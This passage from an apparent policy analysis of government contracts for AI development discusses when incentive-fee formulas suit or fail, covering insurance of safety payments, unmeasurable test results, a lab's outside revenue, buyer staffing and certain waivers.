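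Insurance could undo these incentives. If the lab insured its $80m safety payment and charged the premium to the project, the project would be paying to weaken them. ESA does not normally allow contractors to charge it for insuring penalties or incentives. The specimen clause goes further and forbids the lab to insure the payment even at its own expense.

### When a buyer should not use a formula

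A formula is a poor choice when the buyer can't measure the result. The Department of Defense advises that such work often needs a fixed fee or an award fee. Suppose the assessor passes half of unsafe models and fails a quarter of safe ones. A lab with a safe model can then expect only $20m more from the $80m payment, on average, than a lab with an unsafe one. The lab could gain at least that much elsewhere by skipping two months of work. The project would do better to spend its money improving the tests.

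The same is true when the lab's outside interests are much larger than the fee. If a lab with $81bn of annual sales lost 1 per cent of two months' sales through delay, it would be about $45m worse off after costs, and would hide a fault unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 56 per cent. If it lost 5 per cent, it would be $225m worse off, and the early lab would hide the fault even if it were certain to lose all $143m of its held fee. No fee of a normal size can fix this, so the project would have to rely on its own staff inside the lab, control over the model's release, and the right to stop the work.

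Results that depend on other people don't suit a formula either. NASA has advised its buyers against bonuses for results outside the contractor's control, and the Department of Defense advises against paying for results that the contractor would achieve anyway. Often the buyer only needs to drop the unsuitable bonus. But if no useful bonuses remain, it should drop the formula too.

A buyer that can't estimate the cost should pay for a study first. Before its major projects, ESA funds a feasibility study and an early design phase, with two competing teams where possible. Under budget pressure, it has asked the winning team for a firm or maximum price for the main work, although its rules also permit cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts. An AI project could pay two labs for small training runs and safety plans, then decide whether it knew enough to set a target.

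Until then, a fixed fee for an agreed team over an agreed period may be the best choice. Under this "term" form of the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the lab earns its fee by supplying the agreed effort, whatever the work produces. The buyer has to watch spending closely, but the lab loses no fee by reporting a fault and earns nothing extra by hurrying.

Some buyers lack the staff to administer a formula fee. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, an agency must have enough people to manage a cost-reimbursement contract before it signs one. To use the specimen clause, a buyer needs auditors who can tell safety work from ordinary work, engineers who can judge a repair plan, and officials who can price a change without relying on the lab's figures. Without them, the lab would in practice decide what counted as safety work and when the clock stopped.

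A buyer should not sign this clause if it would accept the model regardless of the model's score. This might happen if the governments had promised the model by a fixed date and had no other supplier. The lab would soon realise that it was certain to get a waiver, and for any large fault it would earn more from the waiver than from the repair. In that case, the governments should hire a second lab or give up the fixed date before they negotiate a fee.
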